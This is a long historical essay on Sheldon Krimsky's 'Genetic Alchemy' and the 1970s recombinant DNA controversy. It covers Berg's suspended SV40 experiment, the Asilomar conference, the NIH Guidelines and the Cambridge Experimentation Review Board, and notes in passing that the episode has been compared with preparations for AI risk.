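# Sheldon Krimsky's "Genetic Alchemy" and the recombinant DNA controversy as a precedent for AI

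## The book, its author and the dispute it records

*Genetic Alchemy* (MIT Press, 1982) is Sheldon Krimsky's history of the recombinant DNA controversy. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, and some feared that the results might cause disease. They paused part of the research in 1974, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to decide how to resume it, and worked under federal safety rules from 1976. In the summer of 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents whether it should go ahead. Krimsky, who taught urban and environmental policy at Tufts University, sat on that board.

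### Splicing DNA, and what people feared

DNA is the molecule that carries genes, and a gene is, roughly, the instructions for one protein. Recombinant DNA (rDNA) is made in the laboratory by joining DNA from different organisms. The method that made this easy uses two enzymes. *Eco*RI cuts DNA at a particular short sequence and leaves ends that stick to any other end cut by the same enzyme, and DNA ligase seals the join. Researchers can use these enzymes to insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome. A bacterium that contains the plasmid passes the gene to its descendants, so a flask of culture holds an enormous number of copies.

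According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, worked out the sticky-end shortcut with a colleague in 1972. Its appeal was obvious because Peter Lobban, another Stanford student, had already proposed in 1969 that bacteria carrying the genes of higher organisms could make human hormones.

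The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) because geneticists and biochemists were used to working with it, but it also lives in the human intestine. Berg described the resulting worries to Grace (2015), whose case study *The Asilomar Conference* compares the episode with preparations for risks from AI. One worry was that someone might give *E. coli* the gene for botulinum toxin. Others were that genes for antibiotic resistance might pass from it to bacteria that cause serious disease, and that a cancer gene in a gut bacterium might start an epidemic of cancer.

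Krimsky sorted scientists' letters on the subject, written between September 1974 and February 1975, into eight kinds of scenario, some much stranger than these. Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, considered what would happen if genes for fixing nitrogen got into organisms that lack them. He thought a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, but that it would disturb the planet's biochemical cycles. He wrote that a few thousand extra cancer deaths seemed less significant by comparison.

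### An experiment nobody finished

The alarm began with an experiment that Mertz planned but did not finish. In December 1970 she had joined Berg's group, which studied SV40, a monkey virus known to cause cancer in animals. She wanted to copy the virus's genes in *E. coli* to study what each one did. By June 1971 she had isolated a suitable plasmid and shown that the bacterium would take it up. She then went to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York for a three-week course on animal cells and viruses, and described the project when the class discussed safety.

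Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was appalled. He told Mertz so and then telephoned Berg. Pollack reasoned that the genes cause cancer in animals and the bacterium lives in people, so bacteria that escaped might colonise people and carry the genes with them. Berg was annoyed and argued back. He then consulted colleagues, whose reactions were mostly negative, and spent a night talking it over with the MIT virologist David Baltimore. Baltimore recalled, in a passage Grace reprints from Krimsky's book, that the two thought the hazard improbable "but could not argue that it was zero". Berg suspended the work that winter. Fear was only part of the reason, because according to Krimsky he had also weighed what the experiment was likely to yield.

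David Jackson, a postdoctoral researcher in the group, had already joined SV40 DNA to the plasmid in October 1971, but nobody in the laboratory put the hybrid molecule into a living cell. At a meeting the next summer, someone asked Mertz whether she had put her own, later version into one, and she answered that she had sterilised it instead.

Mertz chose restraint for herself within about a week of Pollack's objection, though accounts of the episode tend to credit Berg. Berg was worried about an accident, and Mertz was also worried about the technique working as intended. She said that even a one-in-10<sup>30</sup> chance of real danger was more than she wanted to answer for. But she had also come from MIT, where a biology course had covered the eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation, and Yi quotes her as holding "the radical point of view that we shouldn't go around developing genetic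 engineering". She thought society should decide whether a discovery benefits it. When scientists met at Asilomar in 1975, the organisers limited the agenda to accidents and deliberately left out genetic engineering and military uses.

### Keeping organisms in

Scientists had some reason to doubt that laboratories could contain what they made. Around the time of a 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, Berg had the staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and all of them had been exposed, though nobody reported falling ill. Many people entering the field were biochemists with little training in handling germs, who sucked liquids into glass pipettes by mouth and poured bacterial cultures down the sink.

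Physical containment uses laboratory barriers and procedures, such as protective clothing and airlocks, to keep organisms in. The 1976 rules graded it from P1, the lightest, to P4, the strictest. Biological containment uses a host organism so weakened that it should not survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, disabled strains of *E. coli* so that they depended on a nutrient the experimenter had to supply and would starve if they reached the sewer.

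The geneticist George Church told Grace that this theory had a flaw. The easiest way to make a disabled strain is to delete a gene it needs to produce some nutrient, but the wild *E. coli* in guts and sewers still have that gene, and when they break open, their contents can feed the disabled cells. Church and colleagues repeated some of the old experiments and found that the disabled strains survived. No known illness resulted, but the second barrier was weaker than people believed when they relied on it.

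### Krimsky as witness and historian

Before writing the history, Krimsky had served on the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board (CERB), the residents' panel, and on the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which drafted and revised the national rules. He kept writing on related subjects, and Tufts University's *Books* page lists his titles on biotechnology, risk and commercial influence on science up to 2022.

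Krimsky worked from letters, testimony and speeches, and drew heavily on a collection of interviews at MIT that the historian Charles Weiner started in 1975, a few months after the Asilomar conference. Over four years Weiner's team interviewed 122 people, 36 of whom had been at the conference. The collection is valuable mainly because the interviews took place within a few years of the events, many of them before anyone knew whether the feared diseases would appear.

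In *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a German study of the collection, Leber (2025) sees that closeness as a problem. Weiner wanted to disprove the idea that science is neutral and free of values, and asked questions with that aim. He had also witnessed the controversy he was interviewing people about and, in Leber's view, reflected surprisingly little on how that affected the evidence. Krimsky had two roles as well, first as an interviewee and then as a historian using the archive. Leber argues that the Cambridge dispute takes up so much of the collection that Krimsky and others who relied on it turned a fairly ordinary piece of local politics into a legend of democratic science.

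This warning is fair for the Cambridge chapters, where Krimsky had the most at stake. It applies less to the chapters on risk, because readers can compare the scientists' memories with their own letters. Participation is also not the only source of error. Leber's summary, for example, describes Berg's team putting SV40 DNA into *E. coli*, a step the laboratory refused to take, according to Yi's reconstruction.

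### Two letters turned into arguments

Krimsky rewrites those letters as explicit arguments, with premises and a conclusion, so that a reader can see what each scientist had to assume. This is unusual for a historian. A reviewer in *Contemporary Sociology*, whom the publisher quotes, called this use of formal logic one of the book's unique attributes.

Take Bernard Davis, a professor of bacterial physiology at Harvard Medical School, who wrote to Berg in September 1974 to say that the public had nothing to fear. Krimsky's version of the letter (p. 125), which Grace reprints, comes to this:

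1. New combinations of DNA arise all the time in nature, including in the human gut.
2. Whether a new combination spreads depends on its selective advantage, meaning how well it survives and reproduces against its competitors.
3. The combinations made in laboratories have no such advantage in nature. If they had, they would already be widespread.
4. So only laboratory workers are at risk, since they might catch an infection.

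The argument depends almost entirely on the third step, which needs a strong reading of the first. Combinations like the ones in the laboratory must already have arisen in nature; it isn't enough that bacteria swap DNA there. Otherwise, the absence of these combinations from the wild doesn't show how they would fare there.

In the opposite case (pp. 118–119), a scientist named Chakrabarty was interested in giving *E. coli* genes for digesting cellulose, the tough plant fibre in roughage. Curtiss, who designed the weakened strains, replied to him and then changed his mind four days later. He reasoned that undigested cellulose helps keep the bowel healthy. If the resident gut bacteria broke it down, people would lose that benefit, bowel diseases including cancer might become more common, and lives might be shorter. Chakrabarty answered that where food was short, people could get calories from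 plants that now pass through them undigested.

Curtiss's argument needs a medical premise about roughage, and it needs the altered bacteria to settle in the gut in large numbers. Davis's argument rules out the second premise, but Chakrabarty can't easily attack it, because feeding people this way would require the same bacteria to thrive in the same place. Cellulose could plausibly be an exception to Davis's rule, since a bacterium that can eat something its neighbours cannot might well have an advantage. Davis could answer that if it did, such *E. coli* would already be common. The two men's disagreement therefore depends on whether such bacteria had already evolved and failed to spread, which neither letter could settle.

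Some evidence on the question already existed. Renato Dulbecco, a virologist in London, argued that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* has no advantage in the intestine and soon disappears, and that bacteria carrying plasmids disappear even faster. This counts against Curtiss's view, unless the plasmid first moves into a hardier bacterium. Later findings have mostly supported Davis. Berg told Grace that scientists now know cells and microbes in nature constantly take up foreign DNA, and that nobody can point to a harmful incident from the recombinant DNA method.

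Krimsky was also interested in who bore the burden of proof. He observed (p. 87) that the leading scientists wanted evidence that a scenario was plausible before they would take it seriously; it was not enough for the scenario to be consistent with known facts. The opposite rule would require researchers to show that their work was safe. Curtiss's scenario fares badly under the scientists' rule but well under the opposite one.

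Laying arguments out like this helps readers find the assumption an argument depends on, but it is much less useful for judging how likely that assumption is. A passing speculation in a letter, once it is set out with premises and a conclusion, looks as solid as a view someone has held for twenty years.

### What reviewers made of it

Davis made a similar complaint in his *Nature* review, *Along the road to Asilomar* (Davis, 1983). He was hardly a neutral reviewer, since the book criticizes one of his own letters in detail. His view had not softened by the time the review was reprinted in *Storm Over Biology* (Davis, 1986). In an added note, he wrote that Krimsky could not admit error in any of the public's earlier fears, or in his own objections as the rules were relaxed.

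Although his review was critical, Davis called the book scholarly in its chronology and a useful source, and granted that Krimsky had tried hard to present all sides. He thought the book's most interesting contribution was its suggestion that young molecular biologists had absorbed the period's distrust of experts and so felt virtuous about airing their doubts in public. But he saw the same distrust in Krimsky, whose outlook he summed up as "science is too dangerous to be left to the elitist scientists".

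Davis more specifically accused Krimsky of inconsistency. He said Krimsky accepted that the eventual relaxation of the rules might be right, yet rejected the evidence for it at each step while treating "even the most far-fetched contrary arguments" with respect. Davis also objected that the book did not account for the money and research time the publicity had consumed, or the needless anxiety it had caused. He thought it inappropriate and potentially paralysing to ask scientists to prove that something could not happen.

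Davis had the stronger case on the biology. By 1983 the research had grown enormously and made nobody ill. He also argued that foreign DNA should nearly always handicap a bacterium, because it upsets the balance of genes the bacterium depends on. This argument does not assume that nature has already tried everything. Davis says Krimsky reported it but was not convinced by it.

Other reviews were kinder, and *Science Books and Films* recommended the book for university reading lists. But Leber notes that two reviewers, Nanette Newell in *BioScience* and Jane Setlow in *Environment International*, accused Krimsky of bias because he had sat on the Cambridge board. The accusation is reasonable up to a point, but it would also disqualify Davis and most of the people who knew the subject in 1982.

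Krimsky and Davis agreed on a surprising amount. Both thought the scientists at Asilomar had been guessing at the risks, and both noticed that molecular biologists were judging questions that belonged partly to specialists in infectious disease. Davis concluded that a small expert committee should have assessed the danger first, and that the public should then have helped decide whether to accept it. Krimsky thought that when experts guess, their values and interests influence the guess, so other people are entitled to a say in it.

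## How the biologists regulated themselves, 1973 to 1976

In 1970 American scientists mostly chose their own experiments and ran their laboratories as they liked. According to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, the government set compulsory safety standards only for work with radioactive materials, tumour-causing viruses and human subjects. Nobody had written rules for joining the DNA of different species, so the biologists who did it began writing their own.

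### Two votes and a letter

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, spoke at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal summer research meeting in New Hampshire. He revealed that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used *Eco*RI to join two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Someone called out that biologists could now combine any DNA. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, two researchers then asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. The two researchers got about half an hour on the last morning.

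The participants who were still there held two nonbinding votes. An overwhelming majority voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to study the problem. A smaller majority voted to make the request public. The chairs made the request in the Singer-Söll letter, which *Science* printed in September. As an example of what biologists could now do, they cited joining animal-virus DNA to bacterial DNA. Berg had suspended an experiment of that kind, cloning SV40 genes in *E. coli*, more than a year earlier.

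Krimsky (p. 95) noticed that the leading scientists became worried when people without exceptional skill could do the work. One can read this as snobbery or as prudence, since a hazard grows with the number of people who can create it.

### A pause that nobody could enforce

The Academy asked Berg to take charge, at Singer's suggestion. He chose six colleagues, who met at MIT for a single day in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July they did. The Berg letter divided the experiments into three classes:

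- **Type I:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. Scientists should defer these.
- **Type II:** joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. Scientists should defer these too, and the SV40 experiment was one of them.
- **Type III:** joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids or to phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists should weigh these carefully but could go ahead.

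The milder treatment of animal DNA was partly tactical. Baltimore explained (p. 86) that the case against the first two types was obvious enough for people to accept "without a lot of deep thinking", while the arguments about animal DNA were vaguer and might have reduced support for the letter. Richard Roblin, who drafted the letter, reported a more principled reason (p. 87). Biologists had some idea how a tumour virus might behave in a bacterium but no idea how an unknown stretch of animal DNA would, and in this view caution should be based on what is known. That is a strange rule for a new technology, because it gives people more freedom to do the experiments they understand least.

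Berg's group had no power over any laboratory. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, did not want the group's letter to look like a private message between colleagues, so the Academy made the group an official committee before releasing the letter. When Cohen learned that no plasmid specialist had been at the meeting, he threatened to write his own letter, so Berg invited him, Boyer and others to sign the group's.

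Berg and Singer say everyone observed the moratorium, including people who thought it foolish. It lasted seven months and covered a small field whose members knew one another. Fredrickson notes that several researchers broke a less famous agreement. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, had made hybrids of SV40 and a human respiratory virus, and NIH let him share them only with outside researchers who signed a promise to take precautions.

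### Four days at Asilomar

The Berg letter also called for an international meeting. About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, came to Asilomar on 24 February 1975, along with 16 journalists. NIH was the main funder, and Berg decided on the final invitation list. Baltimore told the opening session that if the people in the room could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

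Three working groups reported, and the group on plasmids and phages presented a long, cautious scheme for classifying experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they probably had too little. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without such restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

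The group on animal viruses was responsible for the tumour-virus experiment. It had misunderstood the timetable and drafted its report the night before the conference. Every member except Lewis thought that most of the work could go ahead under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses. Lewis wrote a minority report arguing that such experiments should wait until someone had developed safer vectors, the plasmids or viruses that carry foreign DNA into a host. That same day Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on biological containment, and the idea gained support. A day later the virus group issued a unanimous report that endorsed both physical and biological containment for putting viral DNA into bacteria, which gave Lewis most of what he wanted.

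A panel of lawyers spoke on the last evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg for an invitation, explained who might sue a scientist whose organism made somebody ill, and said that the Secretary of Labor, who was responsible for safety at work, might have authority over the scientists' laboratories. Dworkin recalled that points any lawyer would find elementary struck the audience as "novel, shocking and frightening". Berg thought the session changed the outcome, because people who had wanted to carry on as before now saw that they could not leave without making recommendations. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist from Caltech, was dismayed that his colleagues seemed more worried about paying damages than about giving somebody cancer.

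The organisers spent that night drafting a statement. They did not plan to put it to a vote because, as one of them later admitted, "we thought we would be voted down". Formally, they didn't need a vote. Krimsky points out (p. 143) that their job was to make recommendations to the Academy after hearing the participants, and Berg told the meeting that the paper was the committee's own.

Brenner then asked for a show of hands on whether work should resume with safeguards, and support was overwhelming. Berg went through the rest of the statement section by section, and as the lunch bell rang he called for a vote on the whole statement. Four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics. Cohen protested that he could not endorse wording he had not seen.

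This vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Anderson, one of the conference's harshest critics, told Fredrickson that he had voted yes because he hadn't had time to consider all the issues. Sinsheimer thought the published report differed in several significant ways from the draft that people had voted on.

### Rules with money behind them

The next day the RAC, which NIH had set up at the Berg group's request, held its first meeting and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. From then on, a biologist who ignored the statement could lose a grant.

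The permanent rules took another sixteen months. At Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1975, the RAC overrode a subcommittee's draft, and 48 biologists petitioned NIH, complaining that the committee had substantially lowered the safety standards. The committee reviewed three competing drafts, and NIH held public hearings before issuing the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines banned a few experiments and set levels of physical and biological containment for the rest.

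The Guidelines had little legal force. They were not a regulation, and NIH enforced them by contract, having institutions sign an agreement to comply. But Baltimore told Grace that NIH supplied more than 90 per cent of the research money, and the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute made the same demands of the scientists they funded. NIH did use its control over funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients without authorisation. Fredrickson, by then director of NIH, imposed penalties that affected Cline's existing grants and made new ones harder to get for three years.

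The Guidelines were voluntary for companies. Berg and Baltimore both say that industry followed them anyway, and Berg thinks companies were more careful than universities. He attributes this to companies having money for secure buildings and neighbours who would have picketed them. By about 1980, firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were sending proposals to the RAC for review. This makes general compliance plausible, but the claim that every company complied rests largely on the memories of Berg and Baltimore, who helped design the system.

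### The bills fail and the rules loosen

Congress considered making the rules law, and some members wanted to go further. Berg remembered a senator from Arkansas calling the research the most dangerous work ever undertaken in the country and recommending a ban. Singer thought a law would be too inflexible, and wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". She and other well-known scientists later testified against the bills, none of which passed.

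Berg believes that the founding of Genentech and its first sale of shares persuaded politicians that a ban would hurt an American industry. Genentech was founded in 1976, before the main fight over the bills in 1977 and 1978, but it first sold shares to the public in October 1980, too late to have influenced that fight. The scientific case for a law was also getting weaker. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, scientists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen.

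Berg and his colleagues had always meant to start strict and relax the rules as evidence came in. Relaxing them took longer than they expected, and NIH made no substantial change until the end of 1978. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, explains the delay in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of the controversy. The 1976 Guidelines had no clear procedure for revising them, so a proposal to loosen them could look like an attempt to break them. By early 1979 even Singer was complaining that the RAC had begun to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

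NIH had meanwhile enlarged the committee to include more people from outside science, and in the early 1980s the rules loosened quickly. By about 1982 the RAC had essentially finished the job Asilomar had foreseen for it. Some of Asilomar's organisers had already supported proposals to abolish the committee and make the remaining rules voluntary, but Fredrickson kept it. Walters estimates that the affair set the research back by two or three years at most. He is a sympathetic source, but even a sceptic might accept that delay as reasonable caution about a hazard that nobody could then measure.

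### Krimsky's objections

Krimsky objected mainly to how the scientists reached their decision. He did not think a conference run like Asilomar was a good way to make public policy. His criticism started with the agenda, from which Baltimore had excluded human genetic engineering and weapons (p. 106). In Krimsky's view, that left a review of the hazards of experiments that the participants wanted to do (p. 109). It took no account of commercial use or deliberate misuse.

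Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, traces this objection to an older debate. Since the late 1950s, biologists had speculated publicly about cloning people and improving human heredity, and philosophers and theologians had objected. The Asilomar conference narrowed that debate from the proper aims of biology to laboratory safety. When members of the public later raised the older questions, molecular biologists accused them of confusing fact with fiction, though scientists themselves had popularised those ideas.

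Berg and Singer replied in 1995 that the excluded uses were speculative and "certainly not imminent", and that there was too little time. Commercial and medical uses were closer than their reply suggests. Eli Lilly had sent someone to Asilomar because it made insulin. Insulin made by engineered bacteria was in human trials by 1980, the year Cline treated his patients.

Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, quotes Baltimore telling the conference that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and that the meeting would not deal with that use. The plasmid group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against engineered weapons. The organisers left this out, and Berg offered a vaguer sentence about experiments that should not be done with the containment then available. The Soviet Union had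 already started a weapons programme using recombinant DNA.

The organisers have a better defence of their narrow agenda. Berg told Grace that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare, and events partly bear this out, since the Soviet government signed the treaty banning biological weapons and continued its programme. Baltimore adds that the conference could agree because it stuck to questions the participants knew something about. Berg contrasts it with later meetings on embryonic stem cells, where people argued about when life begins without reaching agreement. The narrow agenda probably did make agreement possible. But the agreement covered only laboratory safety, and Krimsky argued that people should not mistake it for a policy on the whole technology.

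Krimsky also objected to the choice of participants. Most worked in fields that stood to gain from the research, few came from the health sciences, and nobody represented environmental interests (pp. 151–152). The organisers could have asked medical and environmental societies for nominations, or invited papers from anyone. Krimsky admitted that they would then have risked losing control of the issues, which was what they feared most.

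Self-interest affected how scientists judged the risks. Berg noticed that they readily saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the controversy, said he was free to worry because his career did not depend on the technique. If it had, he thought, he would probably have found a reason not to worry.

Berg's answer is that the press was there. Journalists could ask questions and join the evening conversations, and they had only to hold their stories until the meeting ended. That is a good answer to a charge of secrecy, but it does little about the conflict of interest, because the scientists still made the decision.

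Cobb also notes some prominent absences. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, told a friend that he would be reluctant to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, though he would take the risk with fruit-fly genes. He never said so in public. Niels Jerne, a Danish immunologist, joined the organising committee but took no part, perhaps because he was ill or thought the whole thing was wrong. Cobb doubts that Crick would have made much difference, and thinks Jerne might have made agreement harder.

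Matthew Meselson's absence was the more serious loss, and there is no sign that anyone considered inviting him. He was a geneticist who had isolated a DNA-cutting enzyme and had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons.

Nobody came from Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, either. One of its leading members, Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, had isolated a single gene in 1969 and then called a press conference to warn against the work, according to the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025). Krimsky reports that Berg invited him. The group instead sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, and Brenner said most people read it and threw it away. Jonathan King, another member, thought one left-wing guest among 150 people would have been a set-up. The organisers were therefore not solely to blame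 for the group's absence, but the conference still lacked a view that became important as soon as the public took notice.

Krimsky's remaining objection was that the scientists had guessed at the risks, which they did not deny. Their defence is that they guessed high and corrected the guess later, as they had promised. Krimsky was not satisfied with the corrections, and thought that the few risk experiments NIH sponsored had left some core questions open. One experiment that NIH took up in those years involved polyoma, a tumour virus of mice, and was a way of testing whether Berg had needed to give up similar work in 1971.

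### The complaint from the other side

Cohen and Boyer disliked Asilomar for nearly opposite reasons. Boyer called it a nightmare, a week of accusations and shouting that left him unable to sleep. Cohen complained of "almost religious fervor" and said that "a steam roller had taken over" and that people with contrary views were afraid to express them.

Both men had a stake in the plasmid work that the rules would restrict. Watson and Lederberg were not too frightened to object, though their Nobel Prizes made objecting easier. Scientists had also faced pressure not to raise safety concerns. In 1973 Cohen and Boyer cut a sentence about possible biohazards from a draft paper after a reviewer called it ridiculous.

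Even so, Krimsky's evidence supports part of their complaint. The plasmid group was angry about how the organisers had summarised its work, and its chairman, Novick, wanted the full report published. The organisers refused because they feared it would look like a minority report (p. 147). Krimsky thought the meeting had shut out people who wanted more caution, while Cohen thought it had silenced people who wanted less. Both can be right, since a committee that badly needs a united front has reason to discourage dissent of either kind.

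The meeting also seemed to Boyer like a self-serving attempt to regulate science before the government did. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes it more kindly, as scientists performing responsibility in front of witnesses so that nobody else would impose it on them. Berg believed that this openness won the public's trust.

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that it did so only for a while. He sees the conference's real legacy as the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which may protect their autonomy in the short run but eventually produces distrust. The first few years also fit Berg's account poorly. Petitions, hostile hearings and attempts to stop the research in court followed within about two years of the conference. This doesn't prove that self-regulation caused the hostility. Some of it might have come anyway, and secrecy would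 surely have made it worse.

### Whether the precautions would have worked

Nobody is known to have come to harm from the research, but this does not show that the Guidelines worked. If the organisms were harmless, nobody would have fallen ill even if the containment was useless. There was still no known harm after NIH relaxed the rules, which suggests that the organisms were safe and that the rules were never really tested.

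How much the Guidelines would have helped depends on the danger. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions prevent half the stomach aches. If a single escape would wreck civilisation, they extend the average wait for disaster from one month to two. The Guidelines might have been a good response to the first kind of hazard and nearly worthless against the second.

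It is also uncertain whether the scientists would have stopped if the risk had looked worse. They banned some experiments and observed the moratorium, but some of them held that no experiment should ever be forbidden, and most wanted to get back to work. Grace thinks clear evidence of danger might have overcome their reluctance to stop, but is much less sure that a shared hunch that the risk was moderate would have.

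Baltimore told Grace he did not know whether the preparations would have worked. He suggested asking, for each particular disaster, whether a given safeguard would have prevented it. Grace mentions that a more direct check would be to find out how often harmless organisms escaped from laboratories after Asilomar, but she did not attempt it.

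## How Cambridge, Massachusetts put the research before a citizens' board

Under the draft federal rules, experiments graded P3 needed a laboratory with controlled access and air pressure low enough to keep air from flowing out. Harvard did not have one. On 19 February 1976 it ran a classified notice in the *Cambridge Chronicle* announcing a meeting about a grant to "renovate" space for work on animal cells, tumours, viruses and plasmids. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came to the meeting.

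*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the plan became known outside the university. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building might catch something, and Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if Harvard built the laboratory. At MIT, members of Science for the People surveyed 150 technicians, students and others that spring. They drew attention to poor safety training and the lack of an occupational health service and clean places to eat. Even without a theory of gene transfer, it is clear that people with nowhere clean to eat might swallow what they work with.

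Worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to a meeting of Harvard's research policy committee. She had watched *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about a lethal microbe from space, the night before, according to the Distillations podcast episode *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025). On 8 June the weekly *Boston Phoenix* put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and the story reached Mayor Alfred Vellucci.

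Vellucci had reasons to worry about the research besides his long fight with Harvard, whose Yard he had once proposed paving for parking. His voters in industrial East Cambridge lived close to their workplaces, and he strongly suspected that his own father had died of a disease caught at work. He could act on that worry because Massachusetts let its cities remove or prevent causes of sickness, whatever NIH thought of the research.

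### Two nights at City Hall

The council held hearings on 23 June, the day NIH issued its Guidelines, and on 7 July. Crowds overflowed the room and high-school students sang "This Land is Your Land". Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, and asked whether they could guarantee there was no risk at all.

Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist whose own work was at stake, replied that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. Councillor David Clem asked what he would do if one did. Ptashne said the chance was extraordinarily low, and Clem told him he hadn't answered the question. Clem was right, because Ptashne had given a reason to go ahead with the research but hadn't said how he would handle an accident.

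Clem had decided that he could not judge the biology, so he looked at who had written the rules. He told Maxine Singer that people with a stake in an activity should not both promote and regulate it. Jonathan King, the MIT biologist from Science for the People, compared the Guidelines to "having the tobacco industry write guidelines for tobacco safety". He also told the council that people in the laboratories in his own building got sick. Singer, who had urged caution at Asilomar, was surprised to be counted among the unconcerned.

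Vellucci proposed stopping all recombinant DNA work for two years. Ptashne protested that this would halt nearly every experiment in his department, including many that nobody thought dangerous. The council instead voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported that autumn. Scheffler says the pause covered all recombinant DNA work, but the activists' version is more believable because they were complaining that research at lower containment levels was continuing at both universities. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and created CERB, the residents' board, to advise the city.

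### Nine appointees and eight votes

The council left the choice of members to the city manager, James Sullivan. In his memorandum of 6 August, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two obvious designs. A mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would turn into a contest to sway the neutrals. A panel of scientists would not work either, because the dispute was among scientists, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not made up their minds. He therefore asked residents from different walks of life:

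- Francis Comunale, a physician and the city's health commissioner, as chair
- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, as vice-chair
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, secretary to a Catholic hospital's board of directors
- John Brusch, a physician certified in infectious diseases
- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker
- Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
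- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor

Distillations and the local news site Cambridge Day both say the board had seven members, but Sullivan's list has nine. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, write that the chair gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. The board reported to the health commissioner, so the chair would have been voting on advice to himself. That left eight voters, four men and four women.

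Sullivan looked for open-minded board members but did not fully succeed, since Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People. The board's finding was unanimous, so Krimsky could not have decided the outcome alone, but he may well have influenced which questions the board asked.

Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research in Cambridge might have "any adverse effect on public health within the City". The board could request reports and laboratory plans from Harvard and MIT, question officials, and hire consultants if Sullivan approved. It had no power to compel witnesses, stop experiments or make rules.

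The members met for more than four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation. The members heard both sides, much as a jury would, from witnesses ranging from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. One member later compared reaching agreement to jurors wearing one another out. Unlike a jury, the members also helped decide which issues were still unresolved, and they visited the researchers. *From Controversy to Cure* recounts how Phillip Sharp, who later helped found the biotechnology company Biogen, hosted them at MIT and explained what its scientists planned to do.

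### How lay members tested the experts

The board could not repeat the experiments, so it examined the basis for each assurance of safety. According to Krimsky's comments, which Park and Thacher printed with their article, the board found that many assurances relied on analogy, deductions from evolutionary theory, or extrapolation from a small amount of data. Bernard Davis, for example, argued from evolutionary theory that laboratory combinations could have no advantage in nature.

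Some members also doubted that results from tests under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory. Others noticed that the federal rules mainly addressed the short-term spread of organisms. If an escaped organism caused an illness years later, people might not connect it to the organism. The board therefore recommended a national registry of people doing the research, so that epidemiologists could follow their health.

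An intelligent outsider can use questions like these to expose a weakly supported claim, but not to determine how large the risk is. Scheffler writes that the board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". The research could hardly have met that standard if the members had applied it literally, but they accepted that some doubt would remain and asked for closer monitoring.

### From recommendations to law

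The board reported on 21 December 1976 that P3 research could proceed. On top of the NIH Guidelines, it wanted the universities to do the following:

- write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff
- put technicians and at least one outside member of the community on their biohazard committees
- use a weakened host, at the level NIH called EK2 or stricter, in every P3 experiment
- check that the host strain was pure and test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics
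- try to detect whether the organisms were surviving in laboratory workers, including in their intestines
- investigate unusual illnesses among those workers and report them to the city

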